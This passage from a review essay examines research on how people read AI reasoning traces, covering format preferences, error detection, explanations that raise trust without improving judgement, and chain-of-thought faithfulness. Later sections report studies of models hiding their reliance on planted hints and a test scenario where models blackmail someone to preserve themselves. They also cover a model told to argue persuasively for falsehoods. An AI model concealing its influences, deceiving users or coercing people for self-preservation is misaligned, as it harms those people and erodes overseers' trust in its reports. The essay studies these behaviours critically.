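| Direct answer | 3 (6%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain chain of thought | 11 (22%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Self-consistency | 0 (0%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 (26%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Least-to-Most | 11 (22%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 3.52 | 3.28 |
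| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 (14%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 3.54 | 3.08 |

The other five participants saw no difference between the formats. Self-consistency has larger counts because each participant judged three of its solution paths. The localisation column includes only answers that named a step in a faulty trace, so it leaves out errors that participants missed altogether.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed reasoning but are better at checking plain chains of thought. Plan-and-Solve got the most votes, but when participants flagged a step in a faulty Plan-and-Solve trace, they identified the faulty step only 57.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for plain chain of thought. They also raised more false alarms about Plan-and-Solve traces.

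### How large is the mismatch?

Overall, only two more participants preferred Plan-and-Solve to plain chain of thought, 13 against 11. Across eight narrower questions about which format was best for particular purposes, plain chain of thought got the most votes, with 91 against 87 for Plan-and-Solve and 83 for Least-to-Most. Better evidence for the researchers' conclusion is that 31 of the 50 participants chose a format with visible structure as their overall favorite (Plan-and-Solve, Least-to-Most or Buffer of Thoughts), though these formats made up half of the options.

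The difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance. Participants raised two false alarms over 26 correct plain chain-of-thought traces and five over 26 correct Plan-and-Solve traces. If the formats were equally prone to false alarms, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some of these participants may only have been unsure.

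The gap in locating errors is much harder to explain by chance. If only chance were at work, the same test gives a probability of about 0.4% for a difference as large as 21 of 22 versus 12 of 21. The test treats the answers as independent, although many came from the same people, but the result is still good evidence that participants had more trouble locating the planted errors in the Plan-and-Solve traces.

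Participants flagged between 92% and 96% of the faulty traces in every format, with plain chain of thought lowest at 22 of 24. Combining these rates with the false alarms gives a d′ of about 2.8 for plain chain of thought, 2.6 for Plan-and-Solve and 2.2 for Least-to-Most. All of these are high, and even the largest difference, 0.6, is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.7. The format had no clear effect on how well people could tell sound reasoning from unsound, although it did affect how well they could say where the fault was.

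The study design may partly explain the high detection rates. Participants saw the same problem six times, in a mix of correct and incorrect versions. Anyone who noticed that one version disagreed with the rest could flag it without following the argument, but would then have to guess which step was wrong. The traces averaged about four steps, so a guess would be right about one time in four.

Plan-and-Solve may also have made the scoring stricter. If a plan contains a mistake, the working that follows will repeat it, and a judge might reasonably blame the later step where it takes effect. That judge would have noticed the mistake but be scored as failing to locate it. Lim and colleagues don't report which wrong steps people chose, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

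Comparisons that involve Least-to-Most or Buffer of Thoughts are less reliable. On the HotPotQA questions, the researchers planted errors only in these two formats, because in the others they couldn't change a fact cleanly without altering the source passages. The localisation figures for the other four formats therefore come only from arithmetic and logic. The published results combine the test sets, so readers can't compare all six formats on arithmetic alone. The comparison between plain chain of thought and Plan-and-Solve doesn't have this problem, because both had errors planted in the same two sets.

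### People's answers depended on the question

Several of the participants' opinions did match their performance. They rated plain chain of thought easiest to understand and Buffer of Thoughts hardest, and they were best at locating errors in the first and worst in the second. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, plain chain of thought was the most common choice, with 16 people. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 people chose Least-to-Most and 10 chose plain chain of thought, the two formats in which participants located errors most often. Only five chose Plan-and-Solve.

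Plan-and-Solve did well on other questions. Sixteen people said it made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, while only four said this of plain chain of thought. It also ranked first for judging whether the reasoning was reliable and for understanding how the steps relate to each other. The vote for overall helpfulness may partly reflect how confident a format made people feel. If so, developers would learn more by asking users which format made mistakes easiest to spot, although 50 students are weak evidence for that advice.

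Least-to-Most had the highest rate of false alarms and the second-lowest rating for ease of understanding, yet participants who named a faulty step in it were right 90.5% of the time. Lim and colleagues treat its popularity for error-finding as a misjudgement because of the false alarms. But some participants said specifically that it helped them locate errors, and the 90.5% accuracy supports that claim. Splitting a problem into small questions might well make each answer easy to check while giving a nervous reader more places to suspect a fault.

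The trust ratings give little support to Lim and colleagues' warning that people rely heavily on the formats they prefer and feel little need to verify them. When participants rated whether they would verify the reasoning, on a scale from 1 ("definitely") to 5 ("would not"), Plan-and-Solve averaged 2.64 and plain chain of thought 2.44. Participants leaned towards verifying every format, and plain chain of thought had the highest reliance score. The researchers planted errors only in the error-finding task, so the traces that people rated for trust were correct and relying on them was no mistake. To show misplaced trust, an experiment has to include wrong answers that people can accept.

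The questions about structure can't show whether anyone understood the reasoning either. Lim and colleagues asked participants to name the step where the approach changed, the step that mattered most and the step that introduced an important supporting fact. They had no answer key, because the dependencies between steps are hard to define unambiguously. Instead, they counted how often people named any step as the change of approach, which ranged from 45% for self-consistency to 64% for Buffer of Thoughts. For the other two questions they measured how much people agreed, and agreement was modest at best. Two readers might disagree about the most important step because one of them misunderstood the argument, or because two steps matter equally.

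One result does bear on comprehension. Many participants could apparently point to a bad step without being able to say what was wrong with it. After flagging a step, participants had to choose the type of error from a list that included an incorrect calculation, an incorrect assumption and a missing step. Of the 109 answers that located the planted error, only 43 also identified its type. For Plan-and-Solve, the figure was 0 out of 12.

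The labels may be part of the problem. A judge could call step 2 of the class-average trace a false rule, or could say that the trace is missing a step that checks whether the classes are the same size. Both answers show a good understanding of the error, but in a test scored like this one, a judge who chose "missing reasoning step" would lose the point. Asking judges to explain the error in their own words would distinguish those who understood it from those who guessed.

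### Easy to follow, or good to learn from

Legibility can also conflict with a trace's value as training material. Developers often train small models to imitate traces from larger ones. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* whether the traces that teach models best are also the easiest for people to follow. In a shorter paper on the same work, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, readers gave raw traces from DeepSeek's R1 the lowest ratings.

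The questions concerned events that overlap in time. One lists a man's jobs with their dates and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. The researchers trained four small models on four kinds of text that led to such answers: R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, post-hoc explanations, and very short traces that a program generated by rule. For the jobs question, the program would label the relation "during" and quote the line about the museum.

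Three of the four models became most accurate after training on the raw traces, while the program's traces were among the least useful. Human ratings ran the other way. The researchers recruited 100 people, showed each group of 25 one kind of text, and had everyone rate five examples on five-point scales. On "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion", the raw traces scored 3.46 and the program's traces 4.84. The raw traces also scored 4.65 for mental demand, against 2.31. (Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings could not be 3.46, so they are presumably averages.)

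These ratings measure how readable people found a text, not how well they understood it, so the mismatch is between perceived readability and how much a model gained from the text. Readers of the raw traces may have understood less than the other readers, or they may have understood just as much but found the reading tiring. In both cases, developers have good reason not to assume that one text will suit both models and people.

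Two of the ratings also show why readers' impressions should be checked with a test. People agreed more strongly that there were "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps" in the summaries (4.54) than in the full traces (3.33), even though summaries leave things out. They may have meant that the argument held together without the detours, but without the original they couldn't know whether the summary had also dropped a needed step. The program's traces were rated highest (4.86) for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, even though the program had assembled them by rule.

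### What a preference vote can support

Preference votes are good evidence for some claims. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression*, built a program that shortens mathematical traces by deleting words, sometimes down to a fifth of the original length. An older program tended to break formulas into fragments. AI judges scored the new program's output higher. Five human experts also cast 1,000 votes on pairs of shortened traces, and they strongly preferred the new program's output when the cuts were severe. A reader can see at once that half a formula is missing, so these votes are some evidence about legibility. They would be much weaker evidence about a text from which a program had neatly removed a necessary step.

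*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes a model reason about pictures of social situations in three labelled stages, called perception, situation and norm. In one example, someone asks, "Are we planning a grocery store opening here or what?" The model describes a cluttered counter in the perception stage, treats the remark as a hint to tidy up in the situation stage, and selects the answer that fits in the norm stage. Crowd workers compared these staged traces with ordinary chains of thought on 100 items, with three workers per item. They preferred the staged traces 61.8% of the time and rated them higher for logical coherence, at 3.77 against 3.29 out of 5.

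Park and colleagues write that the preference rate suggests that their traces "better support human oversight". They argue that labelled stages let a reader see whether the model misread the picture, the situation or the social norm, whereas an undivided chain hides where the error is. But the workers were told that there was no correct answer, and they voted on which trace was "more helpful for answering the question" without having to locate an error.

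The reasoning behind the claim is plausible, and labelled stages may well help with pictures. But Plan-and-Solve also marks its parts clearly, and Lim and colleagues found that people often named the wrong step in it. The tasks differ too much for that result to refute the claim about staged traces, but it shows that the benefit needs measuring. Park and colleagues themselves point out that if a model invents details at the perception stage, the structure makes "ungrounded inference more legible rather than more correct".

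Another possible reason for the vote is that some workers may simply have preferred the trace with the right answer. In most of the paper's tests, models answered more accurately with the three stages than with an ordinary chain of thought. Park and colleagues chose equal numbers of items with correct and incorrect answers, but they report only the overall preference rate. Splitting it by correctness would have shown whether workers also liked the staged traces when those traces were wrong. Asking workers which of the three stages had failed in the wrong traces would have tested the claim about oversight directly.

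## Does reading a trace help people judge the answer, or only make them readier to accept it?

Lim and colleagues compared formats of reasoning with one another, and even their "direct answers" included some working. To find out whether reasoning helps at all, researchers have to show some people only the answer and others the same answer with a trace or an explanation. The second group often approves more answers. If the extra approvals fall mainly on correct answers, the text has improved people's discrimination (d′). If they fall on correct and incorrect answers alike, it has only lowered the threshold at which people approve (c), though the same text can have both effects.

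### More acceptance without better decisions

Evidence of readier acceptance predates today's chatbots. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested people on three datasets with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. In earlier experiments, explanations had improved joint decisions only where the AI alone outperformed both the person alone and the two together. People can then raise their scores by following the AI more often. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, people benefit from the AI only if they know when to follow it.

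Participants made better decisions with the AI than they or the AI made alone, but the explanations didn't add to this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on both its correct and incorrect answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*).

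An explanation that raises approval of both correct and incorrect answers can still help people judge them, depending on the sizes of the two increases. Suppose it raises approval of correct answers from 60% to 80% and approval of incorrect answers from 50% to 55%. People are now more willing to approve answers, including wrong ones, but they are also better at telling right from wrong, with d′ rising from about 0.25 to 0.72.

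*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a less favourable balance. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and decided whether that person earned more than a certain income or, for a student, would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants also read an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

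People followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none, but their accuracy didn't detectably change. Since most predictions were right, following more of them should have improved accuracy. If 14 of 20 predictions are right, for example, each extra right prediction someone accepts gives them one more correct decision, and each extra wrong one gives them one fewer. Their accuracy stays level only if they accept as many extra wrong predictions as extra right ones. Since there are only 6 wrong predictions and 14 right ones, the acceptance rate must then rise more than twice as much for the wrong predictions.

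Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. This suggests that the explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. But the analysis was unplanned, and failing to detect a change in accuracy doesn't rule out a small one.

The extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than the neutral ones did, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. They also slowed people down, even though timing started only once the whole explanation was on the screen.

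### Exam problems beyond the readers' reach

The explanations in these experiments were mostly short justifications. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) also tested full reasoning traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They wanted readers who could engage with the text but not solve the problems themselves, so they gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's hardest engineering entrance exam.

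Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek's R1, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct verdict. Four of the problems were the same for everyone and the other four came at random from a larger pool. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw R1's full trace.
- The third saw a summary of the trace, which another model had written in under 250 words.
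- The fourth saw a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct. A different DeepSeek model wrote it on request, for wrong answers as well as right ones.
- The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

One problem is to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. Adding the integral to the same integral with x replaced by −x removes the denominator and leaves an ordinary integral, which gives the answer π²/4 − 2. R1's trace includes this shortcut, a doubt about whether it is always valid, a second derivation of it and the calculation. The summary names the shortcut and gives the result but omits the derivation, so its readers have to take the crucial step on trust.

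| Shown with the answer | Answers approved | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary | 58.5% | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Explanation for the answer | 66.0% | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
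| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Recall is the share of correct answers that people approved, or H in the first section. The paper doesn't report the last two columns, which follow from its recall and accuracy figures, given that half of the answers were correct.

### Were the traces "persuasive but not informative"?

Palod and colleagues' figures for traces don't fit their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the paper's breakdown by correctness, which uses slightly different totals from the table above, people who saw the trace approved 75.0% of the correct answers, compared with 60.4% for people who saw only the answer. For incorrect answers, the figures were 54.0% and 54.2%. Much higher approval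 of correct answers, with no increase for incorrect ones, is what one would expect if the traces were informative.

The description fits the one-sided explanations slightly better. With them, approval of incorrect answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%, but approval of correct answers rose much more, from 60.4% to 74.0%.

In Palod and colleagues' results, "false trust", the share of approvals that fall on incorrect answers, was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other four groups. Yet they write that only two-sided explanations reduced it below the answer-only level.

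With two-sided explanations, d′ rose about as much as with the full traces, but the threshold, c, stayed where it was without any explanation. The comparison with one-sided explanations is clearer, because the same model wrote both. Adding the case against an answer raised d′ only from 0.46 to 0.54, but it moved c from −0.44 to −0.19. The counterarguments seem mainly to have cancelled the push towards approval.

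Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the model is wrong. When half of the answers were wrong, readers of traces and readers of two-sided explanations were equally accurate, at 60.4%. If each group stayed as accurate on right answers and on wrong ones, but nine answers in ten were right, trace readers would be about 73% accurate and readers of two-sided explanations 66%. With nine in ten wrong, the figures would be about 48% and 55%. Someone checking a weak model, or one whose rare errors are very harmful, should prefer the two-sided explanations.

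The gain in d′ from adding a trace is 0.38. Its standard error would be about 0.26 even if the roughly 200 judgements in each group were independent, which they weren't, because each person made eight. These differences are a reason to reject the claim that traces were uninformative, but they are too uncertain to establish that traces help.

The paper's significance tests compare each of the other conditions with two-sided explanations, so they don't directly compare traces with answers shown alone. Accuracy did not differ detectably between traces and two-sided explanations (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.933). People who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of a correct verdict than those who saw two-sided explanations (p = 0.032). One-sided explanations raised the odds of approving an incorrect answer by 73% relative to two-sided ones (p = 0.017).

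Even these two results are uncertain. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, people were 7.3 percentage points more accurate with two-sided explanations than with answers alone, but the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 17.0. The corresponding interval for the difference in how often people approved incorrect answers after one-sided and two-sided explanations also includes zero. Repeating the study with several hundred people could plausibly change the ranking of all five conditions.

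### How might a trace inform someone who cannot solve the problem?

Even if the gain in d′ is real, it doesn't prove that participants understood the reasoning, because nobody asked them to find a faulty step or explain the method.

Readers may have used cues that require little mathematics. In its trace for the integral, R1 checks its work several times and ends by confirming the result. A trace that leads to a wrong answer might digress more or end with unresolved doubts, and a reader could notice this without knowing calculus. The two-sided explanations offer a similar cue. For the integral, the reasons against the answer are possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd or getting a sign wrong, but none of them occurs in the solution. A reader who noticed how weak these objections were could reasonably have approved the answer. Researchers could test this by rewriting the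 traces in a uniform style, without changing the mathematics, and checking whether the gain remains.

After each verdict, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often about the one-sided explanations (83.0%) and least often about the full traces (56.5%). Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations, given only the problem and the answer.

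People who found a trace helpful in this sense approved 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. People who did not find it helpful approved 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. These percentages imply that the first group accepted about 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the incorrect ones, a d′ of only 0.2. The second group accepted about 53% and 22%, a d′ of 0.8. People who felt they understood the model therefore tended to approve its answers whether or not they were correct. But people rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so those who had judged an answer wrong may have dismissed its reasoning for that reason.

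The traces seemed to help people who didn't already know the answer. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone, 61.7% with the trace and 64.0% with the two-sided explanation. On problems they said they couldn't solve, the figures were 46.7%, 58.9% and 56.7%. On problems where they said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. Those groups are small, but long reasoning could well distract someone who already has a good answer.

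### Reasoning problems that people can work on themselves

In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 participants worked on ten logical reasoning problems that people could attempt without special knowledge. The problems were in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and each had an AI chat window beside it. For one problem, participants read Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and picked which of five statements most nearly paralleled it. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per problem but chose the final answer themselves.

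The researchers chose problems on which the AI would get five out of ten right, so always copying it would earn a score of 5.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

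People who saw the full trace solved significantly fewer problems than either other group but thought they had done just as well. They overestimated their scores by 2.44 problems on average, compared with 1.74 for people who saw only answers. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more than the answer-only group.

Two other differences may explain the full-trace group's lower scores. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries for the other groups, but its full traces are hidden, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. They matched the models on the number of problems solved, but the models may still have differed in style and typical mistakes. The full-trace group also had to click a button to see the model's final answer, while the summary group saw the answer along with the reasoning.

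Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped, because it gave people a chance to think before seeing the answer, and that full traces may do more harm than the results show. That is possible, but participants could also continue without clicking, and those who did had to infer the model's answer from the trace, perhaps wrongly. The experiment can't separate the effect of the trace from the effects of the model and the button.

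The comparison between summaries and answers alone doesn't have this problem, since both groups used GPT-5. Their scores differed by 0.07 problems, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to +0.2 for the effect of the summary. Any benefit from summaries on such problems is therefore less than a quarter of a problem in ten. Yet trust was 0.22 points higher with the summaries (p = 0.011), and people found the interaction more interesting and exciting. This is the best evidence in the experiment that visible reasoning can raise trust without improving performance.

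Seeing the reasoning didn't help people recognise their own mistakes either. In every group, they were only about 5 to 7 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones. All three Brier scores were worse than 0.25, the score for always reporting 50% confidence. Participants' estimates of their total scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores. People who enjoyed the interaction more tended to overestimate their scores more, even after allowing for trust, but both ratings were collected at the end of the session, so they can't show what caused what.

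These figures measure how well people judged their own answers. They don't measure how often people accepted the AI's correct and incorrect answers, so they can't be used to calculate a d′ comparable with the exam study's. Participants' comments suggest that they used the text in very different ways. In the full-trace group, 35.3% described the AI as their main source of answers, and one of them "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 20.8% said they worked out their own answer first, then compared it with the reasoning. In the summary group, these shares were 27.5% and 28.6%.

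The two experiments may be compatible, because the effect of a trace may depend on whether readers could solve the problem without it. Someone who can't begin to solve an integral loses little by reading a trace and may pick up a useful hint, while someone who could solve a logic puzzle loses the benefit of their own reasoning if they follow the model's instead. The exam study's results for people who said they already knew the answer are consistent with this explanation. But people who thought they might solve the problem with more time did better with the trace, which fits less well, and neither experiment tested the explanation directly.

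### What the text has to reveal

The experiments support a fairly firm conclusion about trust and a weaker one about approval. Reasoning can raise trust even when it doesn't improve performance. It also often makes people readier to accept an AI's answer, but not always. Summaries and two-sided explanations left the approval rate in the exam study almost unchanged, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall shift in c across their ten datasets.

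Reading the text that accompanies an answer has no consistent effect on how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It probably made them worse at this in the study of income and exam predictions, while traces perhaps made them better at it on the entrance-exam problems. This makes sense, because reading can help only if the texts for right and wrong answers differ in a way that readers notice.

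Reading an explanation sometimes helps people judge the answer. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. A reader can spot two conflicting statements without knowing which is true. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources, which readers can check outside the explanation.

Developers can add such a signal deliberately. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's confidence in a model's answers tracked accuracy as well as the model's own confidence did. With the model's default explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. When the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence, people's confidence became better calibrated and more reliably distinguished correct from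 incorrect answers for all three models tested, though people generally remained less well calibrated than the models. People could improve in this way without following any argument, because the type of explanation itself indicated how far to trust the answer.

A model can also be about as persuasive when it argues for a false answer as when it argues for a true one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to persuade people of assigned answers to two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and allowed it to state falsehoods. In the first experiment, each of 123 students had five conversations with it. The last was about a question they had been unsure of, and the model always argued against their original answer. It persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and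 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that was not significant. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

This is a harsher test than reading an ordinary trace, because the model was trying to persuade and could answer objections. However, across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues did find an advantage for true claims among participants who were already very confident. People who know something about a question can apparently resist some bad arguments. When participants were unsure, a fluent argument gave them almost no help in telling whether it was right.

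A model's track record helped participants only when they learned the correct answers. With feedback after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Participants who got no feedback apparently didn't notice, over several conversations, that the assistant was wrong every time.

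## Can readers tell how the model used its own reasoning text?

In the entrance-exam study, readers most often said a text helped them understand how the model reached its answer when the text was an explanation that a different model had written afterwards. A full trace is more likely to reveal the process, because the model wrote it before answering. But even a reader who follows every step can't tell from the trace what the model would have done if a step had been missing or different.

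### Traces that help without being sound arguments

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one from the text so far, so it can use results it wrote earlier. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating a trace as this kind of stored state. It distinguishes "reasoning tokens", the symbols the model computes with, from "reasoning text", the same symbols as an English speaker reads them. In the class-average trace, the 75 in step 3 could help the model write step 4 whether or not the model used the false rule in step 2.

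Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested this idea by training small models on synthetic school mathematics problems, for which a program can check every step of a trace against the problem. For one model, they scrambled the words in roughly the first 30% of the sentences of each training trace. The model learned to write a scrambled block followed by a few normal sentences, and none of its traces passed the check. It still solved 75% of the problems that took 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. Nobody could have followed the whole text as an argument, but the final sentences were intact and the scrambled block still contained the right names and numbers, so either may have helped the model answer correctly.

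Models trained only on valid traces also wrote invalid ones, and did so more often as the problems got harder. Their training problems took up to 15 operations, and at that length only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23.

Just over half of those 750 traces contained no mistake that a reader could find without going back to the problem. In the paper's running example, a manatee's organ total is its number of salivary glands plus its number of ileums (part of the gut). A trace could instead add the number of manatees in each marsh to the number of ileums and still get the right total, because the number of manatees happens to equal the number of salivary glands. A judge who checks only the sums would approve this trace.

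Tidiness isn't a reliable sign of good reasoning either. Such models compute only the quantities a question needs, which earlier researchers took as evidence of planning, but this tidiness came largely from the training examples. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its own traces at 15 operations left out everything unnecessary, compared with 99.9% after the usual training.

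These models are tiny by current standards, so the 31.6% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for a commercial system. Puduppully and colleagues also say they didn't measure whether the traces faithfully record the models' computation. A model can produce an invalid trace while doing sound computation that never appears as text.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

A trace is faithful to the extent that it reports what influenced the answer. Researchers often test this by introducing an influence themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, an AI judge checked whether the trace acknowledged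 relying on the hint.

The models made 10,276 such switches and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the traces. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation and 79.4% for a hint that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. In the other 30% or so of traces, a reader could follow every line and not learn why the model had changed its answer.

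The rate depends heavily on how researchers define acknowledgement. A second method, which accepted certain key phrases and sent the remaining traces to a panel of AI judges, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. A search for key phrases would count that as acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance would not. Young reports that an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Young found 74.8% for R1, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient.

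People who read only the final answer are less likely to learn that the model used a hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the answers did. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise internally. The gap isn't good evidence of concealment, because a short answer leaves out most of a trace, but the user loses the information either way.

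An unmentioned hint might leave a sign in the trace, such as a sudden bad step that an attentive reader could catch. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint had changed a model's answers, and for each took a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the opening of the trace, and let it finish the trace 100 times. They repeated this with longer and longer openings.

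The model ended at the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was pasted in, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint seems to have affected the answer through many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. These models often begin a correction with "Wait", and that word appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. It's hard to see how someone reading a single trace could notice a missing correction.

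Traces can also contain reasons that had little effect. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to preserve themselves. Some traces include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive. The researchers removed these sentences and regenerated the text until the idea no longer appeared, which took about one to four attempts. The models still blackmailed almost as often as before. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. This is good evidence that the sentences about survival had little effect, but weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part, because the hint experiment showed that something can influence a model without appearing in the text.

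### Fifty questions about a missing sentence

None of this directly tests human readers. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg did so in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using traces that R1 and another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote for 15 school arithmetic problems. They established which sentences depended on which as follows:

1. They picked a target sentence in the trace and deleted one earlier sentence.
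2. The model wrote the target sentence again from the shortened text. It always chose the likeliest next token, so that any change came from the deletion and not from chance.
3. Another AI model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original in meaning and role.
4. If the sentence had changed substantially, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the target.

Eighty people then each answered 50 questions. Every question showed the trace up to the target sentence and offered four earlier sentences, only one of which was a cause. As a clue, it also showed how the target sentence would begin if the causal sentence were missing.

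Readers chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best of them got 48%. Readers spent a median of 44 seconds on each question. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did any background the researchers asked about.

Pooling the readers' judgements helped somewhat. At least half of the readers chose the same option on 25 questions, and the paper's results section says that option was correct 40% of the time. The abstract says 42%, but 40% is the safer figure because it corresponds to 10 out of 25, while no whole number out of 25 gives 42%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time, but independent guesses would almost never produce so much agreement. The readers shared an idea of what mattered, and on most of these questions it didn't match what the test measured.

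In one question, Carla is downloading a large file when her computer restarts, and she has to begin again. The target sentence is "does that mean she loses all the progress she made before?" Most readers chose the earlier sentence that describes the restart, but the correct answer was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." The correct answer in the paper's example about sprints is similar, "let me break this down step by step".

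### What did the deletions measure?

Readers who chose the sentence about the restart were right about the argument, because the question about lost progress makes no sense without the restart. Deleting that sentence made little difference because the problem also mentions the restart, and the model could still read the problem. In a question about sheep, most readers chose a sentence whose content the trace repeats just before the target, so deleting it also removed no information.

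In the correct answer to the download question, deleting the sentence about breaking down the problem only delayed the plan. The model's new target sentence, which took the place of the question about lost progress, began, "Let me break it down step by step." Macar and colleagues warn that a model often restores deleted content further on, so a single deletion gives a misleading picture of the content's effect.

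Some of the changes were mainly in wording. In a problem about a dance class, the target sentence divides 16 by 4. After the deletion, the model started to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which is the same calculation, but the test counted this as a change. In another question, deleting "Okay, let's see" turned "Wait, is that right?" into a sentence that begins to state the total cost. The two continuations may have been almost equally likely at that point, and when a model always takes the most likely token, a trivial edit can change which continuation it produces.

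The test therefore measures how sensitive a sentence's wording is to single deletions, not which facts the sentence logically depends on or which steps determined the final answer. Levy and colleagues' broader claim, that people's understanding of these texts fundamentally diverges from the model's process, goes beyond what the test measures.

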